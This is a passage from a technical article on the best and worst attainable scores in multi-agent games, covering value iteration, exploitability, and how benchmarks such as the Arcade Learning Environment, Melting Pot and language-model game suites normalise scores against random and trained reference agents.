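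*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, therefore considers the quality of teammates as well as the differences between them. It estimates the highest reward that any partner can earn with each teammate, usually by training a partner for that teammate. In the matching game, this would expose a random teammate, because nobody can average more than 0 with one. *JaxAHT* also compares how the pairs behave, since two teammates may seem to need different best responses only because the trained responses fail after a tiny change in the teammate's play.

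Most of these partners do not adapt much to the agent being tested. Partners that do adapt are more realistic, but they can hide the agent's own failure to adapt. In the matching game, an agent that always plays A gets a perfect long-run score with a partner that copies its last action. *ConventionPlay* (2026) addresses this with a test set that includes hard-coded partners, each following a particular convention, and adaptive partners trained as best responses to various subsets of the hard-coded ones. An adaptive partner can therefore go along with only some conventions, and the evaluated agent has to find out which.

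## Computing the best and worst values in larger games

Proving a limit by hand requires finding a witness, a concrete set of agents that reaches it, which gets difficult once a game has more than a few situations. But if all the co-players are fixed, a computer can find the best and worst rewards, because only one player still has decisions to make.

### From a game to a single-agent problem

The Markov decision process is the standard model of one agent making decisions over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

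If each co-player's policy depends only on the current state of the game, the co-players are another source of chance for the evaluated agent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that averaging the game's rewards and transition probabilities over the co-players' actions gives a Markov decision process for the remaining player. A random co-player gives every action equal weight in this average, and a fixed-action co-player gives all the weight to one action.

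A method called value iteration solves the problem by working backwards from the end. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s with k steps left. With no steps left the total is 0, so V₀(s) = 0. Each further step uses the result of the one before:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₖ(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The lowest total needs a second calculation, with a minimum in place of the maximum:

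vₖ₊₁(s) = min over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × vₖ(s′) ]

Dividing the totals by k gives the best and worst averages over k steps. If the game has a fixed length of k steps, these are the best and worst values. In a game that never ends, the averages converge to the long-run limits as k grows, provided the number of states is finite.

Computing the best and worst values is feasible even in games far too large to work out by hand. In the pursuit game of the 2014 framework, four agents move on a four-by-four grid for six steps. The agents can be arranged in at most 16⁴ = 65,536 ways, which gives fewer than 400,000 combinations of arrangement and step. An ordinary computer can go through these in seconds.

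Many co-players also react to what happened earlier, so each state has to combine a situation in the game with the contents of the co-players' memories. This can greatly increase the number of states. Three co-players with ten possible memories each multiply it by 1,000. A single co-player that remembers the last ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma has 4¹⁰ possible memories, or about a million.

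Sometimes a short summary of the history is enough. The co-player that keeps a running total of the agent's rewards, and blames whenever the total is above 0, needs only six states because the total can only take six values, from −2/3 to 1 in steps of 1/3.

If the agent cannot tell what a co-player remembers, or cannot see its cards, the problem becomes partially observable. The agent then has to base its choices on its whole history of observations and actions, or on probabilities calculated from that history. The reduction fails altogether if the co-players keep learning between runs, because the transition probabilities then change.

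### Four co-players in the prisoner's dilemma

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has no state of its own, so the only states come from the co-player's memory. The table gives the long-run limits of the agent's average reward.

| Co-player | Lowest | Highest | Policy for the lowest | Policy for the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 1/3 | 1 | always Cooperate | always Blame |
| Always Blame | −1 | −1/3 | always Cooperate | always Blame |
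| Random | −1/3 | 1/3 | always Cooperate | always Blame |
| Tit-for-tat | −1/3 | 1/3 | always Blame | always Cooperate |

The first three co-players need no memory, so there is one state and the agent only has to compare two actions.

A tit-for-tat player copies the agent's last action, so there are two states, one where the player is about to cooperate and one where it is about to blame. If the agent blames when the player is about to cooperate, the agent earns 1 now, but the player will blame on the next step. Value iteration accounts for both the immediate gain and the later loss.

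| Steps left | Highest total if tit-for-tat is about to cooperate | Highest total if it is about to blame | Best action now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1/3 | Blame |
| 2 | 4/3 | 0 | Cooperate |
| 3 | 5/3 | 1/3 | Cooperate |
| k, if more than 1 | (k + 2)/3 | (k − 2)/3 | Cooperate |

Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, so the best average over k steps is (k + 2)/3k. This is 0.4 over ten steps and 0.34 over a hundred, and approaches 1/3 as k grows. The agent gets the extra reward by blaming on the last step, when tit-for-tat can no longer respond. The worst average over ten steps is about −0.27. A tester who runs ten-step matches should use the range from −0.27 to 0.4, since an agent can score above the long-run maximum of 1/3.

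Discounting can also change which strategy is best. Garrido-Merchán solves the same two-state problem with payoffs of 5 for blaming a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual blame and 0 for cooperating with a blamer. Each step counts 0.6 times as much as the one before. Alternating between the two actions earns a total of 7.81, compared with 7.5 for always cooperating and 6.5 for always blaming. With the payoffs in the table above, always cooperating is best only if each step counts at least half as much as the one before. The limits therefore have to be computed with the same discounting as the score.

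The random agent and tit-for-tat have the same range, but they reward opposite behaviour. An agent that blames on a fraction p of steps averages −1/3 + 2p/3 against the random agent and 1/3 − 2p/3 against tit-for-tat. If its blame rate is the same with both, its two scores add up to 0. An agent that identifies its co-player can get 1/3 with both. Two co-players with identical ranges can therefore still be useful together in a test.

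### Why the anticipation scores are harder

Competitive anticipation (AComp) compares an agent's reward against a co-player b with its reward against a random agent. The obvious approach is to solve the two problems separately and combine the answers:

AComp(a, b) ≤ ½ × [ highest reward against b − lowest reward against random ]

If b always cooperates, this gives ½ × (1 + 1/3) = 2/3. The inequality always holds, but it is only an outer bound. The true maximum may be lower because the agent must earn both rewards with the same policy, without being told which co-player it is facing. On the first step it has seen nothing, so it must behave the same way in both cases.

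How much this matters depends on the length of the match. In a one-step prisoner's dilemma, every agent has an AComp of exactly 1/3 against a cooperator, half the outer bound. In a match of n steps, the best policy is again to blame until the opponent blames, which proves that it is the random agent, and to cooperate from then on. This policy has an AComp of

2/3 − 2(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)/3n,

which is 0.42 for two steps, 0.60 for ten and 0.66 for a hundred. In the long run the few steps before the agent finds out no longer count, and it reaches the outer bound of 2/3.

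*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2014) introduced a general model of this kind of problem, in which one strategy has to work under several possible sets of transition probabilities that the agent may be unable to tell apart. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) distinguishes doing well in every environment from doing well on average, given a prior belief about which environment the agent is in.

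AComp fits the second aim. If a fair coin decides whether b or a random agent fills the slot, and the scorer reverses the sign of agent a's rewards when the random agent fills it, the expected score is ½R(a, b) − ½R(a, random), which is AComp. Agent a still sees the ordinary rewards, so it cannot learn from the reversal which co-player it has.

A computer can solve this version by adding a belief to the state, the probability that the co-player is b. If b always cooperates, the belief starts at 1/2, rises to 8/9 after three cooperative moves and drops to 0 at the first blame. In larger games, the number of possible beliefs may be huge. According to *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022), finding the best policy for such problems is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve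 with a reasonable amount of memory and no time limit. Even storing the policy can take exponentially large space.

The separate calculations give the right answer if one policy solves both problems. Always cooperating earns the highest long-run reward against tit-for-tat and the lowest against a random agent, so an always-Cooperate agent reaches the outer bound of 1/3 without having to find out anything.

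The bound is also reached if the agent can identify its co-player without a lasting loss. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) describes a two-phase strategy for this. The agent first repeats an action and counts how often a particular outcome follows. It then compares that frequency with the one expected in each environment and switches to the strategy for the environment that matches. Match length also matters. *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (2022) studies repeated choices between options whose payoffs depend on a hidden context, and shows that with long episodes an agent can do nearly as well as if it knew the context.

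Sometimes, though, an agent loses too much reward by finding out which co-player it faces. Suppose a co-player in the prisoner's dilemma acts at random until the agent first cooperates, and then blames forever. The agent's highest reward against it is 1/3, from always blaming, and its lowest against a random agent is −1/3, so the outer bound on AComp is 1/3. But as long as the agent keeps blaming, the two co-players behave identically and AComp is 0. Once it cooperates, it averages at most −1/3 against this co-player and at least −1/3 against the random agent, so the true maximum of AComp is 0.

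Cooperative anticipation, ACoop, has the same difficulty. With the teammate b fixed, its formula becomes ½R(a, b) − ¼R(a, random) − ¼R(random, b). The last term does not depend on the evaluated agent, but the first two must again use the same policy a. Finding the full attainable range of either score also requires searching over co-players, because b is no longer fixed.

### Best response, security level and exploitability

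Game theorists use several other limits that are easy to confuse with the attainable range. An example adapted from Garrido-Merchán shows how they differ. Two players alternate between matching pennies and a second game, in which player 1 receives the following rewards and player 2 receives the opposite.

| | Player 2: first action | Player 2: second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: first action** | 0 | 3 |
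| **Player 1: second action** | 2 | −1 |

In both games, player 1 picks its first action with probability 0.8 and player 2 picks its first action with probability 0.25. Player 1 then averages −0.3 in matching pennies, 1.75 in the second game, and 0.725 across the two. Whether 0.725 is a good score depends on what it is compared with.

| Quantity | Who can change policy | Player 1's average |
|---|---|---|
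| Attainable range | both players | −1 to 2 |
| Range against this player 2 | player 1 | −0.375 to 1.375 |
| Security level | player 1, then player 2 in reply | 0.5 |
| Worst case for this player 1 | player 2 | −0.1 |

A best response is a policy that earns the most possible against given co-players. Here, player 1's best response is to always choose its second action in matching pennies and its first action in the other game, which earns 1.375. *V-Learning* (2021) notes that there is always a deterministic best response, meaning one that never chooses at random. Mixing two actions cannot earn more than the better of the two.

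The security level is the highest average that an agent can guarantee whatever its opponents do. Guaranteeing it usually requires randomness. In matching pennies, an opponent that knows a deterministic player's policy can win every step, but a player that tosses a fair coin guarantees an average of 0. In the example, player 1 guarantees 0.5 by choosing each action with equal probability in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, an agent can guarantee its security level of −1/3 by always blaming.

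Running value iteration twice is not enough to compute a security level, because the opponent is no longer fixed. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, the computer can still work backwards, but at each state it has to solve a small game between the two players instead of picking the best action.

Exploitability measures how much a best-responding opponent gains from an agent's weaknesses. The calculation is the same as for a best response, except that the evaluated agent is fixed and the opponent looks for the best reply. In the example, player 2 can hold player 1 to −0.1, which is 0.6 below the security level, so player 1's policy has an exploitability of 0.6.

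*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) defines exploitability for two-player games with opposed interests as the average score of a best-responding opponent that plays half its matches in each slot. If it is 0, no opponent can expect to do better than break even. In other games, a common measure adds up how much each player could gain by changing only its own policy. In a one-step prisoner's dilemma, this sum is 4/3 for two cooperators, because each could gain 2/3 by blaming, and 0 for two blamers. The cooperators still earn more, so low exploitability does not imply a high reward.

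Player 1's score of 0.725 is above its security level, but only because player 2 played badly. A better opponent could have pushed the score below 0. A tester who wants to know how well player 1 did against this particular opponent should instead compare its score with the range from −0.375 to 1.375. The score is a little over 60% of the way from the bottom of that range to the top.

### Proven and estimated limits

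A proof that a maximum is correct has two parts. A witness shows that some agent reaches the value, and an upper bound shows that no agent can exceed it. For a fixed co-player, there is a simple way to certify the upper bound. Find a number c, and a number h(s) for each state, such that for every state and action

r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × h(s′) ≤ h(s) + c.

If these inequalities hold, no policy can average more than c in the long run. Summing them over many steps cancels all the h terms except the first and the last, and the effect of those two on the average shrinks to zero as the match gets longer.

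For tit-for-tat, h can be 4/3 when it is about to cooperate and 0 when it is about to blame, with c = 1/3. There are four inequalities to check:

| Tit-for-tat is about to | Agent's action | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | Cooperate | 1/3 + 4/3 = 5/3 | 5/3 |
| cooperate | Blame | 1 + 0 = 1 | 5/3 |
| blame | Cooperate | −1 + 4/3 = 1/3 | 1/3 |
| blame | Blame | −1/3 + 0 = −1/3 | 1/3 |

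All four hold, so no agent can average more than 1/3 against tit-for-tat. An always-Cooperate agent averages 1/3, so the maximum is exactly 1/3. Anyone can check this table without trusting the program that found the numbers. Reversing the inequality gives a certified lower bound in the same way.

Exact calculation is now possible in some fairly large games. Rudolph and colleagues released programs that compute exact exploitability in five games with hidden information, including a version of tic-tac-toe in which the players cannot see each other's marks. Each game has between about 6 million and 27 million information states, where an information state is everything a player has observed and done up to some point. The programs take less than two minutes on ordinary hardware because they represent the game compactly and, for four of the five games, run many openings in parallel.

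They used these programs to compare seven learning algorithms in a total of 7,000 training runs. The specialised methods based on game theory did no better than simpler general-purpose ones, contrary to a common belief in the field. Earlier studies had mostly measured exploitability in much smaller games or had the algorithms play each other. Small games mainly test whether an algorithm can learn very precise play in a few recurring situations. Head-to-head results are hard to interpret because A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A.

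In still larger games, computing an exact best response is infeasible. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead trained an agent to exploit the fixed opponent, using search and reinforcement learning. In small games, their estimates converged to the exact values. In large games, the agent learned to exploit both weak and strong opponents, including one based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games.

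A trained agent of this kind gives only a lower bound on the maximum. If it averages 0.7, the maximum is at least 0.7, apart from the sampling error in measuring that average. The maximum may be higher even if further training does not improve the agent. Consider a co-player in matching pennies that plays at random until the evaluated agent has made one particular sequence of 40 choices, and then plays Head forever. The highest long-run average for player 1 is 1. But until the sequence is complete, every action earns 0 on average, so nothing guides the learner towards it. By trying actions at random, the learner would need about a trillion steps to hit on the sequence, so its estimate of the maximum would almost certainly be 0. Value iteration would easily find the right answer, because the co-player needs only 41 states to track how much of the sequence is complete.

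A weak exploiter always makes the highest possible score look lower than it is, so the agents in a test seem closer to perfect than they are. When testers use a weak exploiter to measure exploitability, the agent being tested looks safer than it is. An agent trained to score as badly as possible can make the lowest possible score look higher than it is, because its result shows only that the minimum is at least that low.

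A tester can certify an upper bound for a game that is too large to solve by solving an easier version, such as one where the evaluated agent sees its opponent's cards or is told which co-player it is facing. Extra information cannot lower the best possible reward, so the maximum of the easier game is an upper bound for the original. The outer bound on AComp is an example. If a trained agent averages 0.7 and the easier game has a maximum of 0.75, the original game's maximum lies between 0.7 and 0.75. If the easier game has a maximum of 1, the bound is uninformative because rewards are already capped at 1.

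All these certificates require the co-player's action probabilities. A tester who can only play matches against the co-player, as with a person or a program on someone else's server, has to estimate those probabilities. The resulting bound is statistical and may not account for behaviour that never came up in the matches.

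## Estimating the bounds with random and trained agents

Designers of larger benchmarks usually have no proof or exact solution to rely on. Instead, they run a few reference agents and treat those agents' scores as estimates of the limits. A random agent usually supplies the bottom of the scale, and a trained agent or a strong program supplies the top. Min-max normalisation then rescales every raw score so that the bottom becomes 0 and the top becomes 1:

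normalised score = (raw score − bottom) / (top − bottom)

The formula works with any two different numbers, but the result is informative only if the reference agents score close to the real limits. In several well-known benchmarks, some reference agents do not score close to them.

### Atari games and constant actions

The practice began with single-player games. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) tested five learning agents on 55 Atari 2600 games. Each game counts points differently, so they needed a common scale.

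Their simplest scale used only a random agent, dividing each score by the absolute value of that agent's average score. In Freeway the random agent scores almost nothing, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 points turned into thousands. In Asteroids, no learning agent got above 1 on this scale. An average over these two games would depend almost entirely on Freeway.

The normalised score also depends on how many points players start with. If a random agent gets 10 points and a learner gets 50, the learner's normalised score is 50/10, or 5. If the game gave every player 100 points at the start, the same play would produce 150/110, or about 1.4. A scale needs two reference points, and a score of zero is an arbitrary choice for one of them.

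Bellemare and colleagues tried 37 simple agents on Atari games. One agent acted at random, 18 each repeated a different one of the joystick's 18 actions throughout the game, and another 18 did the same 95% of the time and acted at random otherwise. The lowest of the 37 scores became 0 and the highest became 1.

Agents that repeat one action can score surprisingly well. In Asterix, the best of them scored 650, compared with 288 for the random agent and 620 for a human beginner. In Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, doing nothing beat every learning agent, because an agent that does not play loses no points. Comparing the learning agents only with a random agent would have made them look better than they were in such games.

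However, all 37 agents ignore the screen, so a normalised score of 1 only means that an agent matches the best of them. In Asterix the best learning agent scored 987, but a search method that could try out moves in a copy of the game scored 290,700. The range can still be tiny. In Zaxxon the best simple agent scored 2 points. If the lowest scored 0, then LSH, a learning agent that scored 3,365, had a normalised score of about 1,700. This one game made LSH look far better on average than the other learners.

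A third method scaled scores between those of the worst and best learning agents. This keeps every result between 0 and 1, but the best agent gets 1 however badly it plays. In Venture, the best agent got 1 although every learning agent scored far below a human. Bellemare and colleagues recommended using this scale only alongside others.

### How Melting Pot sets its scale

DeepMind's Melting Pot suite combines these ideas. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 environments, called substrates, and more than 250 test scenarios. A scenario consists of an environment, a set of bots as co-players, and a rule for how many slots the bots fill. In some scenarios a single evaluated agent joins a group of bots, and in others a few bots join a group of evaluated agents.

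Researchers can train their agents in the environment for as long as they like, but never with the bots used in the test. The designers trained these bots by reinforcement learning, with rewards chosen to produce particular behaviours, and sometimes combined several behaviours using hand-written rules. In Clean Up, where players must keep a river clean for berries to grow, one bot cleans only when other players are cleaning. The score is the average total reward of the evaluated agents, excluding the bots.

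With fixed bots and one evaluated agent, a scenario is a single-agent problem with a definite best and worst score. But the agents see only part of the world, as an image, and there are far too many possible situations to calculate these scores exactly. Agapiou and colleagues therefore use two reference agents. A random agent gives a rough lower bound. To estimate the upper bound, they train an exploiter for a billion steps in one test scenario, with its bots. The evaluated agents also train for a billion steps, but without the bots.

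In each scenario, the lowest score that any agent gets is rescaled to 0 and the highest to 1. The random agent and the exploiter usually set these bounds, but the evaluated agents are included too, so one of them can set either bound.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the raw scores from the first version of the suite, so readers can follow the calculation. In one scenario, an evaluated agent joins seven bots in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" items, where defecting corresponds to blaming the other prisoner. When one player fires a beam at another, the items the two carry determine their rewards. The bots cooperate until their partners have defected on them twice, then defect against everyone for the rest of the game.

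The lowest score is the random agent's 5.0 and the highest is the exploiter's 60.8, a difference of 55.8. A learning agent called A3C scored 52.3, which is 47.3 above the random agent, so its normalised score is 47.3/55.8, or 0.85. The table gives the results for all the agents. The prosocial versions were trained to increase the whole group's average reward instead of their own.

| Agent | Raw score | Normalised score |
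|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.0 | 0 |
| OPRE, prosocial | 7.5 | 0.04 |
| A3C, prosocial | 8.7 | 0.07 |
| V-MPO, prosocial | 10.1 | 0.09 |
| V-MPO | 33.3 | 0.51 |
| OPRE | 46.8 | 0.75 |
| A3C | 52.3 | 0.85 |
| Exploiter | 60.8 | 1 |

A3C is thus 85% of the way from random play to the exploiter, which may not be 85% of the way to the best possible score. Leibo and colleagues think the best plan is probably to cooperate until shortly before the end, then defect when it is too late for the bots to retaliate. The exploiter may not have learned to do this, and a trained agent's score can only underestimate the maximum. If the true maximum were 80, A3C's score would be 47.3/75, or 0.63.

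### Exploiters that fall short

The exploiter did no better than the random agent in 16 *Melting Pot 2.0* scenarios. The first version had the same problem, and its raw scores show how this affects the scale.

In King of the Hill, two teams of four fight for control of a small area. A team gains a point for every step it holds the area and loses a point for every step its opponents hold it. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so scores run from about −1,000 to 1,000. In one scenario, the random agents and the exploiters both averaged −990.4, so the bots held the area almost all the time. V-MPO, which had not trained with these bots, averaged −3.2. This was the highest score, so it became 1 on the normalised scale, even though V-MPO's team held the area for only about as long as its opponents did.

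Leibo and colleagues attribute such failures to the strength of the bots. An exploiter that loses on every step from the start gets no information about what would work better. Agents that train against each other start with opponents as weak as themselves and improve together.

When an evaluated agent sets the top of the scale, each agent's score also depends on which other agents were evaluated. If a new agent averaged 500 in the King of the Hill scenario, V-MPO's score would drop from 1 to 0.66 without any change in its play.

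The distortion is greatest when all the agents do about equally badly. In Running with Scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players first collect the items they will use, one scenario has an opponent that tries to see what the evaluated agent is collecting and counter it. OPRE averaged 0.02 and the exploiter 0.00. No agent did better than OPRE, so its normalised score was 1. Against an opponent that always plays rock, OPRE did better, averaging 0.07, but its normalised score was only 0.2 because the exploiter averaged 0.39.

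The OPRE score of 0.02 was probably far from the maximum, since Agapiou and colleagues describe a bot of the same kind in their later version as fairly weak. Five of their 16 failures were also in Running with Scissors. For these they trained another exploiter with a different learning algorithm, and it did well, so the original exploiter had failed more because of its learning method than because of the game.

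Some exploiters fall short of the best attainable score because each learns to increase its own reward, while the test score is the average over all the evaluated agents. When a scenario has several evaluated agents, selfish exploiters can lower each other's rewards. In Commons Harvest: Open, for example, apples stop growing back if the players pick a patch bare. In one of its scenarios, the exploiters averaged 16.1 and the random agents 10.1, while prosocial V-MPO agents averaged 24.5. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards within their group might give a better upper bound.

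### Random agents that are not the worst

A random agent's score is often a poor estimate of the minimum, because the agent is not trying to lose. In one scenario of Collaborative Cooking, where players prepare dishes together in a kitchen, Agapiou and colleagues found that the random agent outscored every other agent. The bots it played with could cook well by themselves, and the trained agents interfered with them while the random agent stayed out of their way.

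The raw scores from the first version include a milder case. In one scenario in the kitchen where a counter separates the players, scores ranged from 125.0 for V-MPO to 268.9 for the exploiter, and the random agent scored 198.6. The table compares Melting Pot's scale with one that puts the random agent at 0.

| Agent | Raw score | Lowest agent = 0 | Random agent = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-MPO | 125.0 | 0 | −1.05 |
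| OPRE | 193.0 | 0.47 | −0.08 |
| Random | 198.6 | 0.51 | 0 |
| A3C | 211.7 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Exploiter | 268.9 | 1 | 1 |

The bots would have been slightly better off with a random partner than with OPRE, even though OPRE's 0.47 on Melting Pot's scale looks like a moderate success. With the random agent at 0, OPRE's score becomes negative. Neither column shows the worst possible score. An agent trained to obstruct the cooks would probably score far below 125.0, and putting it at the bottom of the scale would make every other agent look better.

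Random agents can also outscore trained ones in games that reward restraint. When Leibo and colleagues filled every slot of Commons Harvest: Open with random agents, the agents averaged about 30 each, while groups of A3C agents averaged 16.1. The trained agents were good at picking apples and presumably destroyed the patches faster than the random agents did. Prosocial V-MPO agents, which had an incentive to preserve the apples, averaged 65.7.

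The opposite problem occurs in Coins, where two players, each with their own colour, pick up coins of both colours. A player gains one point for taking any coin and loses two when the other player takes a coin of their colour. Both players end up near zero if they take every coin they can, but do well if they each take only their own colour. The random agent got a large negative score, probably because it collected few coins while its co-player kept taking coins of the random agent's colour.

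A lower bound this low makes almost any other score look good. Suppose the random agent gets −300, an agent that takes every coin gets 0, and the best possible score is 100. The agent that takes every coin then has a normalised score of 0.75 without ever cooperating. Agapiou and colleagues watched the trained agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate in Coins, despite their high normalised scores. An agent that takes every coin would be a more useful lower reference, because scores above 0 would then indicate some benefit from cooperation.

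### Fixed references in the Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest in which teams submitted agents for four of the suite's environments, including Clean Up and the prisoner's dilemma. The organisers tested the final entries of 23 teams in 51 new scenarios, with 80 episodes per entry. They normalised the scores on a fixed scale taken from the results in *Melting Pot 2.0*, with the worst baseline at 0 and the best at 1.

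The contest entries were not used to set this scale, so their scores could fall outside it. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond the high score*, a reanalysis of the entries, that a score above 1 means an entry did better than the best baseline, and a score below 0 means it did worse than the worst. With the reference scores from the prisoner's dilemma example, 5.0 and 60.8, an agent that earned 80 would get 1.34 and one that earned 3 would get −0.04.

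Fixed references make a contest fairer because a team's score does not change when a stronger or weaker team enters. But a score of 1 is no longer an estimate of the maximum. Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1, so the best baseline was well short of the limit, which remains unknown. This is unsurprising for Clean Up, where Agapiou and colleagues found that only the prosocial agents had learned to do significantly better than random.

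Researchers still use this kind of scale. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) puts a random agent at 0 and an expert agent at 100 in three small games. The expert is a strong reference player but does not mark the maximum score, so an agent can score above 100. In one game, Adversary, the random agent averages −13.26 and the expert −1.75, so an agent that averaged 0 would score 115.

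### Language models against random and expert players

Random opponents have become useful again as a first check on language models, which may fail to follow the rules or play no better than chance. In some games, however, the strongest models score so well against a random player that the check leaves little room to measure further improvement. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best models, versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, had a win/loss score of at least 90% against a random player.

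The benchmark therefore also uses a chess engine with adjustable strength. Against this engine, o3 at its low reasoning setting reached an Elo rating of about 758, a little above the average player and far below a master. This left plenty of room for improvement, whereas scores against the random opponent were already close to the maximum.

*VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen vision-language models, which process images as well as text, in ten games. Scores were scaled so that a random agent got 0 and an "oracle" agent, the paper's reference for the best play, got 100. Depending on the game, the models played with copies of themselves or with conventional game-playing agents.

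| Player | Average over the ten games |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 100 |
| 26 human participants | 62.7 |
| o3 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.1 |
| Random | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | −6.3 |
| Grok 2 Vision | −6.7 |

Four of the fifteen models did worse than random. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so 31.4 does not indicate what current models can do. It does show that the benchmark was far from saturated when it appeared, and the human average suggests that the gap was not due only to an unreachable oracle score.

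The average hides large differences between games. o3 scored 65.0 in Breakthrough, a board game, but 8.6 in the video game Pong and −0.4 in a coin game similar to Melting Pot's. Xu and colleagues observed that o3 was good at collecting coins but self-interested. Agents that failed to cooperate got high normalised scores in Melting Pot's Coins, but o3 did no better than random in the *VS-Bench* version. The co-players may explain the difference, because a random agent loses a lot to a competent player who takes its coins, while two random agents playing together take few coins and do each other little harm.

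Xu and colleagues also measured how often the models correctly predicted the other players' next actions, but they reported these scores as plain percentages, which aren't directly comparable with the rescaled playing scores. o3 was right 46.6% of the time, and random guessing was right 23.0% of the time. Rescaling o3's overall accuracy in the same way as the playing scores gives (46.6 − 23.0)/(100 − 23.0), or about 31%. Its playing score was 31.4, so relative to chance, o3 was about as far from perfect at predicting as at playing.

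### Ratings with a random player as the anchor

Some benchmarks use Elo ratings, which are based on who beats whom. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a benchmark rates models only against each other, the ratings are relative. *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) rated eight language models in five social games, with GPT-5 highest at 1603 and the weakest model at 1420. These ratings rank the models, but all eight could be close to the best possible play or all could be poor.

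*SocialGym* (2026) anchors its ratings by including a random player whose rating is fixed at 1000. The table shows the median model's lead over the random player in three families of games. The last column converts each lead into an expected share of wins, counting a draw as half a win.

| Type of game | Median lead over random | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden roles | 205 | 76% |
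| Economic | 99 | 64% |
| Normal form, such as rock-paper-scissors | 10 | 51% |

The 10-point lead does not mean that the models play normal-form games badly. In rock-paper-scissors, no strategy can beat a random player on average, so other players cannot rise far above the random player even though it is at the bottom of the scale. Two small models, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-3B, still fell below it, by 97 and 68 points. The ratings also include games between models, so a predictable model can lose points to opponents that exploit it even if it breaks even against the random player.

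In games for more than two sides, *SocialGym* uses only one random player and fills the other seats with models. If every co-player were random, the votes and negotiations would be random too, and the evaluated model would have nobody to persuade. When an action comes in many variants, the random player first picks a type of action and then a variant. Suppose a player can either pass or make one of 99 possible offers. A player that chooses uniformly from all 100 options passes 1% of the time, but one that chooses the type first passes half the time. The "random player" in one benchmark can therefore be quite a different opponent from the one in another.

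### Signs of saturation, and labels for the references

Some current models have already reached the top of newer scales. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tests models in a game about moral hazard, the temptation to serve oneself at the expense of a group. On its measure of team success, the random player averaged 11.7, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100 in every run, so the measure can no longer show improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol.

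Claude Fable 5 scored 0 on the same measure, below the random player. Only 48.9% of its answers were valid, whereas the random player always makes a valid move, which gives the random player an advantage unrelated to strategy. Muse Spark 1.1 had even fewer valid answers but still scored 22.2, so invalid answers don't fully explain Claude Fable 5's score. The random player's score had a standard deviation of 11.3 across three runs, almost as large as the score itself, so a small gap between a model and the random player would mean little.

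*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) uses card and dice games with hidden information, and judges individual decisions instead of results, so a lucky card cannot turn a bad choice into a good score. For several properties of good play, it reports how much of the gap a model closes between a simple "floor" agent and a Bayesian agent, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. As in *VS-Bench*, a negative score means the model did worse than the lower reference.

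None of these scales makes clear how reliable its top reference is. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents learn unfamiliar games, labels the reference score of each of its 20 games "exact", "partial" or "estimated". An exact score is backed by a proof or an exact solver. A partial score is a proved value without a complete proof that it is optimal. An estimated score comes from a search for good play or a cap on the score.

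Labelling bounds as "estimated" is helpful, but the label covers two kinds of number that err in opposite directions. A score found by search may be below the true maximum, which makes normalised scores too high, while a cap may be above it, which makes them too low. If an agent earns 60 points, the best score found by search is 80 and the cap is 120, the agent has reached between 50% and 75% of the true maximum. Reporting both numbers would show how much of the uncertainty in the normalised score comes from estimating the maximum.

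## Comparing scores across games

Min-max normalisation, which turns a score x in a game with lowest value L and highest value U into (x − L) / (U − L), lets scores from different games share a table or an average. The result doesn't depend on the units in which the designer counted rewards, or on where the designer put the zero point. Suppose the designer multiplies every reward by a positive number c and then adds d. An average reward of x becomes cx + d, and the bounds become cL + d and cU + d. The normalised score is then

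[(cx + d) − (cL + d)] / [(cU + d) − (cL + d)] = c(x − L) / c(U − L) = (x − L) / (U − L),

exactly as before. For AComp the d disappears even without normalisation, because AComp is a difference between two rewards.

The proof applies to average rewards per step, and to totals if every episode has the same length. If the length depends on how the agents play, adding a constant to each step's reward can change which policy is best, since an agent that gains a point on every step has a reason to prolong the episode. The proof also covers only changes of the form cx + d. Suppose a game awards a single prize of 0 to 100 points and an agent wins 25, a normalised score of 0.25. If the designer had awarded the square root of the points instead, the agent would have won 5 out of 10, a normalised score of 0.5.

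### One score in three games

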